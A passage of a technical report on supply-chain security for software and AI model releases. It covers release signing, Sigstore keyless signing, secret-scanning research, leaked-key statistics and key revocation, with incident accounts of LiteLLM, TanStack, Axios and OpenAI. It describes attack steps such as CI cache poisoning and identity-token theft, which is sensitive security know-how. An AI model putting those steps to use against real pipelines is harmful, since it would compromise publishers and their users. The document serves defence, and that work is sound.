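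In the Axios case, a separate signing service would have kept the certificate away from the malware. But the malware could have altered the app before the pipeline sent it for signing, and the app would still have passed every check on the list above, because the source repository and reviewers would have been the right ones and the harmful code was in a downloaded package. Rebuilding the app on a second, independent system and comparing the results would catch malware that was only on the first system, but not a malicious package that both systems downloaded. Fixed versions and waiting periods are therefore still necessary with a signing service.

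The service can't check model weights by rebuilding them, because nobody will repeat a training run to check a file. At best, it can compare the file with a hash that the training system recorded when training finished. That would catch changes made between training and release, unless whoever altered the weights could also alter the recorded hash.

Neither OpenAI nor LiteLLM has said it was using a service like this at the time of its incidents, and there seems to be no public data on how often such services stop attacks. The argument for them is based on how the known attacks worked.

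### Narrow tokens

An agent that proposes code changes has to read a few repositories, write to its own branches and open requests for review. It doesn't need to change settings, approve its own proposals or read the pipeline's secrets. If LiteLLM had given the Agent Platform a token with only the rights it needed, the intruder could have submitted suspicious code for review but could not have controlled every repository. That would still have been a problem, because reviewers make mistakes.

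GitHub also runs workflows from branches, so even this token needs a second limit. If a workflow on any branch can access secrets, anybody who can create a branch can read them. LiteLLM's two throwaway branches in October worked this way. GitHub lets owners restrict a secret to particular branches or require a person's approval before a job receives it.

Tokens should also expire. The PyPI credentials in LiteLLM's pipeline in March were long-lived and worked from any computer. LiteLLM later adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which gives a particular workflow in a particular repository a token that lasts minutes, so a thief would have little time to use a stolen one. LiteLLM now also uses keyless signing, which applies the same idea to signatures.

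People give an agent their own token because it takes a minute and always works. Making a separate account takes longer, and its permissions will be wrong the first few times. The Agent Platform was an experiment, and shortcuts seem harmless in experiments. The token kept its broad permissions after most people had probably stopped thinking about the project.

### A second approver with a physical device

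LiteLLM's normal rule was good because an intruder on another continent can steal a token but can't easily use a device in an office. The rule that replaced it also required two approvals, but both could come from anyone holding the right tokens, and the intruder had collected enough of them. Two approvals count as two people only if each requires something a thief can't copy. A hardware security key that a person has to touch would meet that requirement without tying every release to one room.

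The approver also has to see what they are approving. They could not have spotted the change of source on a screen that showed only "release 1.107.0", but they might have if it had also shown the source repository, the commit and the differences from the last release.

Busy teams will want exceptions to signing rules. eMudhra's staff switched off a protection on their hardware modules under an approved exception, and LiteLLM relaxed its rule to get fixes out faster. A company with several approvers, each with their own device, can make urgent releases without weakening the rule. It can also require the same two approvals for any change to the rule.

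The approval requirement must also apply to the account owner, and GitHub's settings may not enforce that. At LiteLLM, the owner's token could override protections that applied to everyone else. Enforcing approval in a separate signing service, or in an HSM that needs two people to unlock the key, prevents the owner from overriding it.

Failing that, the company can watch for changes to its release rules. The intruder spent an hour changing the release repository and finished about half an hour before the malicious version went out. An alert would have arrived between three and four in the morning in California. Even at about six, when LiteLLM began removing the release, it had to wake the people who could take down the container images. A pipeline that automatically stopped all releases for some hours after any change to its rules would not have needed anyone to be awake.

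## Signing releases without a stored key

On 15 November 2026, less than four weeks after the malicious release, LiteLLM stopped keeping a signing key for its container images. Its pipeline now uses Sigstore, a free service that is also the default in the OpenSSF model-signing tool. The method is usually called keyless signing, although the pipeline still generates a private key for each release and then discards it. Users check who signed the file instead of which key signed it.

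### A model release with Sigstore

Suppose a made-up lab, Tern AI, publishes its models with a GitHub workflow named release.yml, which it keeps in a repository named tern-ai/model-release. Once the weights are ready, the release goes like this:

1. The signing tool hashes the model's files and lists the hashes. It does this first because hashing hundreds of gigabytes can take longer than the certificate in step 4 lasts.
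2. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short-lived statement, with GitHub's signature, of which workflow is running, in which repository and on which branch.
3. The tool generates a key pair in memory and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's CA.
4. The CA checks GitHub's signature on the token and returns a certificate that links the public key to the workflow. The certificate lasts ten minutes.
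5. The tool signs the list of hashes and sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's transparency log, a public record that people can add to but can't edit. The log returns a signed proof that it holds the entry.
6. The tool discards the private key. Tern AI publishes the model together with the signature, the certificate and the log's proof.

The model itself never goes to Sigstore. The certificate expires after ten minutes, so the user's tool uses a signed time, from the log or a separate timestamp authority, to confirm that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. The tool can do this offline because everything it needs comes with the model.

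The user also has to tell the tool which signer to expect. For Tern AI, the expected signer is the workflow release.yml on the main branch of tern-ai/model-release, with GitHub as the login provider. The provider matters because the same email address can belong to different accounts at different providers, such as Google and GitHub.

A signing identity can be hard to guess. LiteLLM tells users to expect release.yml on the main branch of BerriAI/project-releaser, although its code is in BerriAI/litellm. Users therefore have to look it up, and an intruder who could edit the documentation could name a different signer, just as they could replace a published public key. LiteLLM also warns against matching the identity loosely. A tool that accepted any BerriAI identity would accept a signature from any workflow on any branch, and the October intruder was able to add workflows on new branches.

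### What keyless signing depends on

A thief who copies Tern AI's one-use key can use it for at most ten minutes, whereas a stored key stays useful until its owner retires it, as Microsoft found with the key it had created in 2016. Tern AI also doesn't have to back up a key, replace it every year or buy a device to hold it.

In exchange, Tern AI depends on its login provider. If GitHub gave a stranger a token for Tern AI's workflow, Sigstore would give that stranger a valid certificate. Login providers sign their tokens with their own stored keys, and Storm-0558 used one such key from Microsoft. Microsoft is also one of Sigstore's login providers, although nobody seems to have reported a forged token at Sigstore. For a person who signs with an ordinary Google account, account takeover is the likelier problem.

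Tern AI also depends on the workflow, because anyone who can edit it, or run their own code inside it at the right moment, can sign as Tern AI.

Sigstore itself could also fail, for example if an intruder got its CA to issue false certificates. The CA has to enter every certificate in a public log, and users' tools reject certificates that aren't in it, so a false one would leave a trace. The log can't stop a rogue insider from releasing models under the company's signature, because it accepts an insider's entry like any other. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates this protection by presenting the log as a way to prevent such releases. The log does make the release visible, but only people at the company are likely to recognise it as unauthorised. Free programs can watch the log for entries under a given identity, but the company has to run one and read its alerts.

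### Sigstore's root keys

Sigstore's CA and logs sign automatically all day, so their keys have to be online. The root keys stay offline. Five people from different organisations each keep one on a hardware token, and any three of them can sign a new version of the list of keys and certificates that Sigstore's tools accept. They held the first signing ceremony in June 2021 and streamed it. Each version expires, so they have to meet and sign again regularly, which also shows whether they still have their tokens.

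If someone stole the CA's online key, three keyholders could take it off the list, and users' tools would pick up the change without being reinstalled. Rewriting the list would take three tokens and the codes that unlock them, so an attacker who only wanted to forge one release would target the online keys, the login provider or the workflow instead.

Developers have little control over how Sigstore protects its keys. Developers who buy an ordinary certificate also have little control over its issuer, and the mistakes at eMudhra and DigiCert were not their customers' fault.

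### The TanStack packages

The TanStack attack of May 2026 is the best test so far of signatures tied to a workflow. *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026), TanStack's own account, reports that an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on npm between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, without stealing any npm tokens. The release workflow logged in to npm with a GitHub identity token, and npm attached a Sigstore-signed attestation to each package recording which workflow had built it.

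SLSA (2026) describes the three steps the attacker took to get into that workflow. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the project that defines these attestations and grades build systems.

1. TanStack had a separate workflow for checking proposed changes. It used a GitHub setting that runs an outsider's code with the project's own privileges. The attacker proposed a change, and the workflow ran the attacker's code.
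2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that workflows share to save time.
3. When the real release workflow next ran, it loaded the cache and with it the attacker's code. The code read the identity token from the memory of the program running the job and used it to publish directly to npm.

According to Tenable's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-45321*, the attacker didn't modify the release workflow. The attestations named the right repository, workflow and branch. A user who checked the exact identity, as LiteLLM advises, would have accepted all 84 packages.

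SLSA replied that the attestations were genuine but the build system wasn't secure enough. Several reports had said the packages carried Level 3 attestations, but SLSA puts npm's attestations at Level 2, which requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the record. Level 3 also requires that one build can't plant files in another's cache and that the build steps can't access the signing credentials. TanStack's pipeline met neither requirement, and SLSA says a Level 3 system would have blocked the poisoned cache.

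This account of the attack seems right, and both rules are necessary. If TanStack had moved signing into a separate job but kept the shared cache, that job could have signed a malicious package without anyone stealing a token.

The reply also includes several concessions. Level 3 doesn't cover the risky setting that let the outsider in. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow, so they have to trust whoever controls it. SLSA also accepts that once hostile code runs inside a trusted workflow, no rule about the resulting attestation can help, because the attestation accurately describes a compromised build.

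SLSA points to one clue outside the attestations. TanStack's own tests had caught a problem, so both runs that published the malicious packages failed. An alert for packages published during a failed run would have gone off within minutes. npm's users don't normally see whether a run succeeded, so TanStack itself would have needed to run the alert.

### Attacks that the check would catch

Nine days before the TanStack attack, Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) argued that an attestation shows who published a package but not whether that person meant to. Its example was Axios, the package that reached OpenAI's signing workflow in March. The attacker tricked Axios's maintainer into installing malware, then took over his logged-in browser sessions. The newsletter argued that if Axios had published through attested workflows, the malicious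 version would have carried the maintainer's genuine identity.

Axios is a weak example for this argument. According to the blog AutoDoc Security Notes, legitimate Axios releases came from an attested pipeline, while the attacker pushed the malicious versions by hand, so they had no attestations. A package manager that required attestations would have rejected them. A more patient attacker might have used the maintainer's GitHub session to start the real pipeline, in which case the newsletter would have been right.

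The check is worth having because it stops packages that an attacker uploads by hand, outside the project's pipeline, as happened at Axios and LiteLLM in March. It doesn't stop an attacker who has compromised the release workflow.

### What keyless signing would have changed at LiteLLM

From version 1.83.0 until October, LiteLLM signed every container image with one stored key. If it had been using keyless signing, the malicious images would very probably have had valid signatures anyway. Jensen and Wang write that the intruder changed the "project releaser repository" and then started and approved a release there. That appears to be the repository LiteLLM now tells users to expect. The certificate wouldn't have revealed the lookalike source either, because it records where the workflow ran, not where it fetched its code.

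The Python package is close to a direct test of this approach. According to PyPI (2026), LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishing, which relies on the same GitHub identity tokens, by 2 April. The malicious package still reached PyPI in October.

Keyless signing would have made the aftermath easier. LiteLLM wouldn't have had to wonder whether the intruder had copied its signing key, or replace the key and tell every user. The log would also have kept a record of the signatures after the intruder deleted the records of the release runs. LiteLLM could have searched it for everything signed under its identity since 10 October, which isn't possible for signatures a thief makes with a copied key.

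Without a stored key, invalidating the signatures on the malicious images would have been harder. After a key theft, the owner retires the key and careful users stop accepting its signatures. LiteLLM's workflow would have had the same identity before and after the attack, so the malicious images would have kept passing the signature check. LiteLLM would have had to publish the hashes of those images, or move its releases to a workflow with a different name and ask users to expect that one.

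The change also makes work for users, who need one public key for images from before the attack, another for those from 24 October to 15 November, and the workflow's identity for newer ones. A Kubernetes cluster can accept either the second key or the identity during the changeover, but then anyone who has the matching private key can still get an image accepted. LiteLLM therefore tells operators to remove the key once they run only keyless releases. Google Cloud's Binary Authorization, which blocks unapproved images, can check signatures only against a public key, so it can't check LiteLLM's new signatures.

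### Hardware or keyless for three kinds of publisher

A lab that trains on a network with no internet connection needs a stored key, preferably in a hardware module, because keyless signing requires a connection to a login provider and Sigstore. The lab could carry the list of hashes to a connected computer and sign it there, but the certificate would then identify whoever used that computer, and someone could alter the list on the way. The lab could also run a private copy of Sigstore inside the network, but it would then have to protect its own root keys. People who download the lab's models can check either type of signature offline.

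For a company that already publishes models from GitHub, keyless signing is probably the better default. It costs nothing, there is no stored key to leak, and the company can check the log to see what its pipeline has signed. The company still needs an isolated signing job and an approver with a physical device. Without those, a hardware key that someone has to touch for each release would be safer, since the TanStack attacker published everything in six minutes without anyone's approval. Large publishers don't agree, and IBM has moved from Sigstore to an ordinary certificate for its newer Granite models.

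The public log also creates a privacy problem because its entries are permanent. A researcher who signs with a personal account puts their email address in the log. A company's entries reveal the name of its repository and the time of each signature, so competitors could notice that a lab had signed something a week before an announcement. They couldn't recover the model from the hash, but they could later confirm that it was the same release. Signing with a stored key avoids these problems. GitHub also lets private repositories sign without a stored key or a public log entry, using its own copy of Sigstore.

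### Why practitioners skip signing

Kalu, Singla and Davis (2024), in *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, interviewed 18 experienced security practitioners at 13 organisations. They found technical, organisational and human obstacles to signing. The practitioners also disagreed about how important signing is, which may help explain why many engineering teams put it off.

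Keyless signing solves some of the technical problems. Kalu and Davis (2026), in *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, studied the public development records of Sigstore and four other systems that tie signatures to identities. These systems reduced the work of managing keys, but the difficulties moved to writing policies, checking signatures, getting the components to work together and fitting everything into existing workflows. LiteLLM's users have already met most of these difficulties. Development records overrepresent people who had a problem and reported it, so the study is better evidence of where the difficulties are than of how many users have them.

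*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) studied only Sigstore, through interviews with more than a dozen practitioners. No new themes emerged after the twelfth interview, which suggests a fairly complete picture of the people sampled. However, they worked at software companies, and the interview studies don't show whether teams that train models have the same reasons for not signing.

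Sigstore's developers propose that machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch sign a model automatically whenever the training code saves it, so that no one has to decide to sign. This would avoid most of the human obstacles, but training code usually loads many outside packages. If signing happened in the same process, each of those packages could reach the identity token, as the attacker's code did at TanStack. To prevent this, the save command would have to pass the model's hashes to a separate signing job that runs none of the training code.

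## Searching for keys that have leaked

A developer that switches to keyless signing still has old private keys and access tokens, some of which may be in a code repository, log or container image that outsiders can read. Secret scanners search for these keys and tokens. The scanners detect private keys more easily than most other secrets, but they usually can't identify what a key signs.

### How a scanner recognises a secret

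The simplest method is to look for known formats. An Amazon access key ID starts with AKIA, followed by 16 capital letters or digits, so a scanner can find it with a regular expression, a short formula for a pattern of characters. The fixed prefix helps the scanner without making the key easier to guess.

Passwords and many tokens have no fixed format, so scanners also measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

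H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by its *i*-th distinct character. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0 bits per character, "password" scores 2.75, and "x7Qm2KfZ", in which every character is different, scores 3. The gap between the last two is small, so entropy works poorly on short strings. The string "abcdefgh" also scores 3. Entropy checks also flag file hashes, which look as random as keys.

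*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) combined formats and entropy with two more filters, which rejected any candidate containing a common word of five or more letters or a run of four characters such as AAAA or ABCD. Together, the filters removed only about 1% of the strings that matched a known format, because a distinctive format rarely occurs by accident.

The most reliable way to check whether a token works is to try it. The scanner sends it to the provider's server with a harmless request, and the server accepts or refuses it. Companies that sell scanning often do this, but academic researchers mostly don't because it means using a stranger's credentials.

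### Linking a private key to what it signs

Software usually stores a private key in a text format called PEM, whose first line contains the words "PRIVATE KEY". A scanner can search for those words, then check that the contents have the structure of a real key. Meli and colleagues found 25,437 RSA keys through GitHub's search, and 25,370 of them passed this check.

Scanners that look for a key's usual format miss keys stored in other ways. An Ed25519 private key pasted into a settings file as 64 hexadecimal characters looks exactly like a SHA-256 hash. App-signing keys are often stored in binary files, which text-only scanners skip.

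A leaked private key doesn't show what it is used for. An access token's format often identifies the provider, whose server can confirm that the token works, but a private key doesn't contain its owner's name and there is no server to check it with.

Whoever finds a leaked private key can compute the public key from it and look for that elsewhere. A developer with an inventory of its keys can easily check whether the public key is on its list. It can do the same with each suspicious 64-character string and raise an alarm only if there is a match. An outsider has to search public records such as certificates, and will probably find nothing there for a model-signing key whose owner only put the public key on a web page.

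### GitHub in 2018 and Docker Hub in 2022

Meli and colleagues searched new files on GitHub from October 2017 to April 2018, and also scanned a snapshot of 13% of its open-source repositories. They found 201,642 different secrets, including 52,625 private keys. None of the RSA keys had a password. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that 76% of the private keys and 94% of the other secrets were sensitive.

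"How Bad Can It Git?" also followed new leaks for 16 days. By the end, owners had removed 19% of the secrets from the current versions of their repositories, mostly within the first day. None of these owners had rewritten the repository's history, so anyone could still find the secrets in older versions. Faster removal wouldn't have helped much, because a newly published string typically appeared in GitHub's search results after 20 seconds.

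GitHub now blocks many recognisable secrets on upload, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The same is true of the finding that TruffleHog, a popular open-source scanner, detected only about a quarter of the secrets, because its developers have since rewritten it.

*Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) examined 337,171 images from Docker Hub, the main public site for container images, and from private registries that outsiders could read. The images contained 1,377,336 strings in private-key formats, but only 62,282 were distinct. The study then excluded damaged keys, known test keys and keys in folders where software libraries keep examples, which left 52,107. About 8.5% of the images contained a private key or some other secret.

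Many of the keys got there automatically. Installing an SSH server, a program for remote login, generates a key that identifies the machine. Each physical computer gets its own key this way, but if the server is installed in a container image, everyone who downloads the image gets the same key. Keys generated by SSH server installation made up 30% of the private keys. Dahlmanns and colleagues found 275,269 machines on the internet using 740 of the leaked keys to identify themselves.

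Few of the 52,107 leaked keys seem to have been for signing software, though one valid code-signing key is enough to sign malware. The researchers found 22,082 certificates for leaked keys, 1,060 of them from public certificate authorities. Only three of those 1,060 allowed code signing, as did 22 from private authorities.

These figures leave out the self-made certificates of most Android apps. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026) describes a search of public GitHub repositories for keystores, the password-protected files that hold app-signing keys. To check whether the exposed keys could be used, the researchers also searched the build settings in the same repositories for passwords and tried to open the files with them. Anyone who has both a keystore and its password can sign an update that phones will accept, unless Google holds the app's final signing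 key.

### Leaked keys and live certificates

GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, has worked with Google to find out what leaked private keys are for. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) took the private keys GitGuardian had found on GitHub and Docker Hub since 2021. They hashed each corresponding public key and searched for the hash in Google's archive of Certificate Transparency logs, the public records of website certificates.

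| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Leaked private keys | 945,560 |
| Keys that matched at least one website certificate | 42,690 |
| Certificates that used those keys | 139,767 |
| Keys with a certificate still valid in September 2025 | 2,622 |

Only 4.5% of the keys matched a logged certificate, so more than 900,000 have no known use. Some were for remote login or private networks, and some came from tests and documentation. Others may be signing keys, but this method wouldn't identify them, because certificate authorities don't have to log code-signing certificates.

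Owners had done little about the leaks. The researchers found only 80 revoked certificates, and only three of those had a compromised key recorded as the reason. Among the keys that leaked on GitHub and had valid certificates, about a fifth had been public for two years or more. The affected organisations included 19 governments and a company that runs a certificate authority.

Ferry and colleagues sent more than 4,300 emails to 1,706 recipients and got 54 replies. They report a response rate of 9%, apparently based on the 600 companies they had identified, but only about 3% of all recipients replied. Among companies whose identity was nearly certain, 36% replied.

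The researchers then asked the certificate authorities to revoke the certificates. GitGuardian later reported that all of them had been revoked. According to the joint study, however, Firefox's revocation data still showed 84 as good in January 2026, and an online check found that another 78, which the data didn't cover, were still valid.

### AI apps and AI companies

Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope host AI apps, small web programs that run a model for visitors. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, scanned 972,546 public apps on the three platforms. They found 3,418 different secrets written into the code or container images of 4,846 apps, about 0.5% of the total. RSA private keys were the most common type, with 662. People also use RSA keys to decrypt files or log in to servers, so probably fewer than 662 were used for signing.

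Hugging Face scans uploads for secrets with TruffleHog. Gu and colleagues take the secrets that remain in uploads as evidence that the scanner misses many, but some owners may have ignored a warning, and outside researchers couldn't distinguish those cases from secrets the scanner missed.

A single leak can also spread when people reuse a container image. The image of an official Replicate app contained an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account, and the images of 76 other apps contained the same token.

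Some developers may have leaked a secret even though they followed the instructions and put it in the platform's protected store, because their program printed it to a log that outsiders could read. The researchers' software flagged 936 apps as possible cases. The researchers checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed 94, so the true number is probably closer to 180.

The security company Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, covers the private companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI firms, except for a few that weren't on GitHub. Wiz found at least one verified secret leak at 65% of the companies it covered. As well as the companies' own repositories, it searched old versions of code, deleted copies, build logs and employees' personal accounts. In a deleted copy of one company's repository, it found a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models.

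That is a serious leak, and if the token also allowed changes, its holder could have altered models before anyone signed them. But all the cases Wiz describes involve access tokens or similar credentials. Wiz also counted a company as leaking if it found even one working token in an employee's personal repository, so we can't infer much from the 65% about how AI companies store their signing keys.

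### GitGuardian's figures for 2025

The largest count is in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). The company found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34% from 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%. GitGuardian benefits if readers find these numbers alarming, but it publishes its method, so readers can check what the numbers mean.

The total grew more slowly than the amount of code. Public commits rose by 43% to 1.94 billion. The number of secrets per 100 commits was therefore

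28.65 million ÷ 1.94 billion × 100 ≈ 1.48

in 2025, and the growth rates imply about 1.57 in 2024. So the rate fell by about 6%, and the record total comes from people publishing more code.

The 34% rise also depends on a revised count for 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites GitGuardian's original count of 23.77 million and warns against treating vendors' measurements like peer-reviewed research. A 34% rise implies only about 21.4 million, apparently because GitGuardian recalculated earlier years with a better filter for false alarms. The recalculation makes the comparison fairer, but readers who use the original figures in the two annual reports will find a rise of about 21%.

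Part of the 81% rise in AI secrets may come from better detection. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and it isn't clear whether the company also ran them on the code from 2024.

Ferry and colleagues report that close to 430,000 unencrypted private keys leaked on GitHub in 2025, about one in 67 of all the secrets leaked there that year. The rest were mostly passwords, tokens and other credentials that give access to accounts or databases.

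### AI-assisted commits

GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits. The 1.5% matches the division above, so it seems to be the number of secrets per 100 commits and not the share of commits with a leak, which would be lower if some commits leaked several secrets.

The 3.2% is harder to explain. GitGuardian's monthly figures for Claude Code peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%) in August and fall to 13 in December. The yearly average can't exceed the August peak and should be well below it, because more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December. But GitGuardian also says that Claude Code accounted for 0.4% of commits and 0.9% of leaks, which works out to about 3.3 secrets per 100 commits. The two calculations presumably count different things, and GitGuardian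 doesn't explain the difference.

Claude Code commits may also differ in kind from other commits. For much of the year they had about twice as many lines, so the leak rate per line may have been close to normal. People probably use coding agents a lot for new projects that connect to several paid services, each with its own key. GitGuardian identifies these commits by a line that names Claude as co-author, which users can remove, so some AI-written code is in the comparison group. By December the two groups' leak rates were about the same.

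*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, includes an example of such a leak. The testers planted fake credentials in a healthcare project and asked an agent to finish and upload it. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded, got full marks for the task but uploaded a file that still contained a planted key. It had opened the file earlier and treated the key as part of the working program. This was a single run, but people make the same mistake because the program stops working without the key.

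### How long leaked secrets keep working

GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% did a year later. LiteLLM's master key shows that an owner can notice a leak and still not revoke the secret.

The retest covers only secrets that a server can accept or refuse, which excludes most private keys. Judging by the certificates that Ferry and colleagues found, the results for private keys may be no better.

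For the same reason, private keys tend to get low priority when a security team deals only with confirmed secrets. By GitGuardian's own risk score, a team that did this would miss 46% of its critical secrets. A developer with an inventory can do better by treating a leaked private key as urgent if its public key is on the list, whether or not any server can confirm it.

### Blocking a key before it is published

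The best time to catch a key is before it leaves the developer's computer. A scanner can run each time the developer makes a commit, and the hosting service can scan the commit again when the developer pushes it and reject it if it contains a key. The second check is needed because developers can skip the first, and the company has to install the first on every machine.

GitGuardian partly credits GitHub's push protection with keeping the number of secrets per repository stable. But it also found 113,000 leaked keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025, which it blames on the delay before protection covers a new service.

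Private keys may also get through, because blocking tools concentrate on tokens from known providers. A developer can test this by trying to upload a throwaway private key to a private test repository. A repository can also refuse certain types of file. Files made for storing keys and certificates were the largest category in the study by Meli and colleagues, and a rule based on file names works even when a text scanner can't read the contents.

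Developers use a file called .gitignore to list files that Git should leave out of the repository. Meli and colleagues found 58 secrets inside .gitignore files. Some developers had apparently pasted in the secret itself.

### Searching history, logs, images and notebooks

A scan of the current code misses most of the places where an old key may survive.

| Place | Why a key can survive there |
|---|---|
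| Old commits, other branches and copies of the repository | Git keeps earlier versions after someone deletes a file |
| Container images | An image consists of layers, and deleting a file in one layer leaves it in the layer below |
| Notebooks, which many AI researchers use to write and run code | The file saves the program's output together with the code |
| Build logs and program logs | A program may print its settings when it starts or fails |
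| Files that the build generates | The build may copy secrets from its environment into them |
| Chat messages and support tickets | People paste in credentials to solve an urgent problem |

Scanners often skip generated files, but *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) reports that, in a scan of open-source Android projects, cloud credentials were unusually common in build-generated files. Nearly 39% of the private keys in that scan were in JSON files, a common format for settings and data.

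Catching keys in logs takes more than one pattern. *SIExBench* (2026), a collection of real defects that exposed sensitive information, includes an AI gateway that masked one provider's keys in its log but printed another provider's in full. Masking works better if the program hides the exact values it loaded from the secrets manager, whatever their format.

AI agents have added new places to search for leaked credentials. According to *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), credentials can appear in the plain-language instructions that tell an agent how to do a task, or in program output that the agent reads. Existing scanners don't cover either place.

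Private repositories need scanning too. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, though the internal figure comes from organisations it has access to, which may not be typical. OpenAI's signing certificates were in internal repositories that attackers got into in May 2026, and scanning those repositories could have found the certificates before the attack.

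Outsiders find leaks as well, so a company needs an address for security reports and someone who reads them. Wiz got no reply, or couldn't reach anyone, in almost half of its attempts to warn AI companies. A mail filter at eMudhra caught the first warning about the company's faulty revocation lists.

### Watching for signatures nobody ordered

Scanning can't find a key that a thief copied and kept to themselves. The first sign of that theft may be a signature or certificate that nobody at the company requested.

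Suppose the made-up lab Tern AI releases two models in November. A monitoring program reads Sigstore's public log, picks out the entries under Tern AI's release workflow, and compares their hashes with the company's list of planned releases. It finds three entries, and the third hash isn't on the list, so it alerts an engineer. Tern AI has to keep the list somewhere the pipeline's tokens don't give write access to, or an intruder could add the third release to it.

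The alert comes after the signature and perhaps after the first downloads, but it can still shorten an attack. An outside researcher reported LiteLLM's malicious October package 26 minutes after it appeared. A program that checked PyPI every minute for versions LiteLLM hadn't planned could have raised the alarm much sooner. It would also have worked in March, when the attackers uploaded packages directly and no signature was involved.

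A company that signs with a cloud key service can compare the number of signatures the service recorded with the number of files the company meant to sign. If an image generator made 1,000,000 images in a day and the service recorded 1,000,040 signatures, the company should find out where the other 40 came from. Failed uploads and repeated requests will explain most small differences, so the company first has to learn how large a difference is normal. This check can't catch a thief who signs elsewhere with a copy of the key, because the service doesn't record those signatures.

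A thief with a copied key also has no reason to log forgeries publicly unless users' software rejects unlogged signatures. Chrome enforces such a rule for website certificates, but Windows doesn't for code-signing certificates. So when attackers obtained DigiCert certificates in other companies' names in April 2026, those companies had no complete public list to watch. OpenAI could check for forged Mac apps only because Apple keeps its own records of notarizations.

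Searching the logs can also show that an owner is still using a leaked key. A new certificate doesn't help if it contains the old public key, and Ferry and colleagues found the same leaked key in 4,614 certificates over three years. Ayrey and Leon, of the company behind TruffleHog, offer a tool that searches the website logs for other certificates with the same key. Ferry and colleagues have started discussions about a public log of compromised private keys, which certificate authorities could check before they certify a key.

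## Revoking and replacing an exposed key

An owner who learns that someone may have copied a signing key has to make other people's software reject the key, preferably without invalidating the legitimate signatures made with it. Many owners never start this process, and more than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked four years later.

### The order of work

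Those who do respond have six jobs:

1. Stop new signatures. The owner disables the key and closes the hole through which it leaked. A thief with a copy can carry on signing, so the owner also asks any outside party that must approve its files, such as Apple for Mac apps, to refuse files signed with the old key.
2. Revoke the certificate. The owner asks the certificate authority (CA) to do this and tells it from what date. If the key has no certificate, the owner can only withdraw the published public key and warn users.
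3. Generate a new key somewhere the intruder can't reach, and get a certificate for it.
4. Re-sign everything that people still use.
5. Tell users what to update, by when, and how to recognise the new signer.
6. Check what the old key signed, by comparing logs and outside records with the list of planned releases.

The owner should start looking for forgeries on the first day, because a forgery in circulation makes everything else more urgent. The hardest decision is when to revoke. Revoking before re-signing makes genuine files fail verification, but re-signing first leaves any forgeries valid for longer. OpenAI's schedule, announced in April 2026, put revocation last, for reasons that apply to few other signers.

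### Timestamps and older signatures

Suppose the made-up lab Tern AI signs its generator's pictures with one key. A thief copies the key on 10 June and Tern AI notices on 20 June. The CA can date the revocation to either day, and a validator that checks for revocation would then treat the pictures like this:

| Picture | Revocation dated 10 June | Revocation dated 20 June |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, timestamp of 3 March | Accepted | Accepted |
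| Genuine, made on 3 March, no timestamp | Rejected | Rejected |
| Genuine, timestamp of 15 June | Rejected | Accepted |
| Forged, timestamp of 15 June | Rejected | Accepted |
| Forged, timestamp of 25 June | Rejected | Rejected |

The second picture fails because the validator has no proof of when Tern AI signed it and has to use today's date. Tern AI should choose 10 June as the revocation date and re-sign its pictures from the ten days in between, though it can't re-sign the copies that customers have already posted. If it doesn't know when the theft happened, the only safe date is the day the certificate was issued, which is the date DigiCert used for the certificates its attackers had collected.

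Version 2.3 of the Content Credentials specification (C2PA, 2026) allows a certificate authority's entry on the trust list to have a start and end date. Validators compare these dates with the signature's timestamp, or with the current time if there is none. The coalition can therefore stop trusting an authority from a certain day while still trusting its older, timestamped records, whereas deleting the entry would end trust in those records too.

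C2PA intends provenance records to remain valid after their certificates expire, but some already fail. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from a pilot project at the Arizona Secretary of State's office that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. They attribute part of this problem to expired certificates, which would cause the same failure in a picture without a trusted timestamp. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

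### OpenAI's 38 days

On 31 March 2026 the malicious Axios package ran in the workflow that signed OpenAI's Mac apps. OpenAI thought the malware had probably not taken the signing certificate, but treated it as stolen. By 10 April, when OpenAI told the public, it had obtained a new certificate, published new builds of all four affected products, and stopped new notarizations under the old certificate. It scheduled full revocation for 8 May, 28 days after the public notice and 38 days after the exposure.

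OpenAI waited because revocation can't distinguish a forged app from a genuine one signed with the same certificate. After revocation, macOS would block new downloads and first launches of both. Waiting gave most people's apps time to update themselves. It was also safer, because someone whose app suddenly won't open will probably search the web for an installer, and OpenAI warned in the same notice about fake ChatGPT and Codex installers in advertisements and emails.

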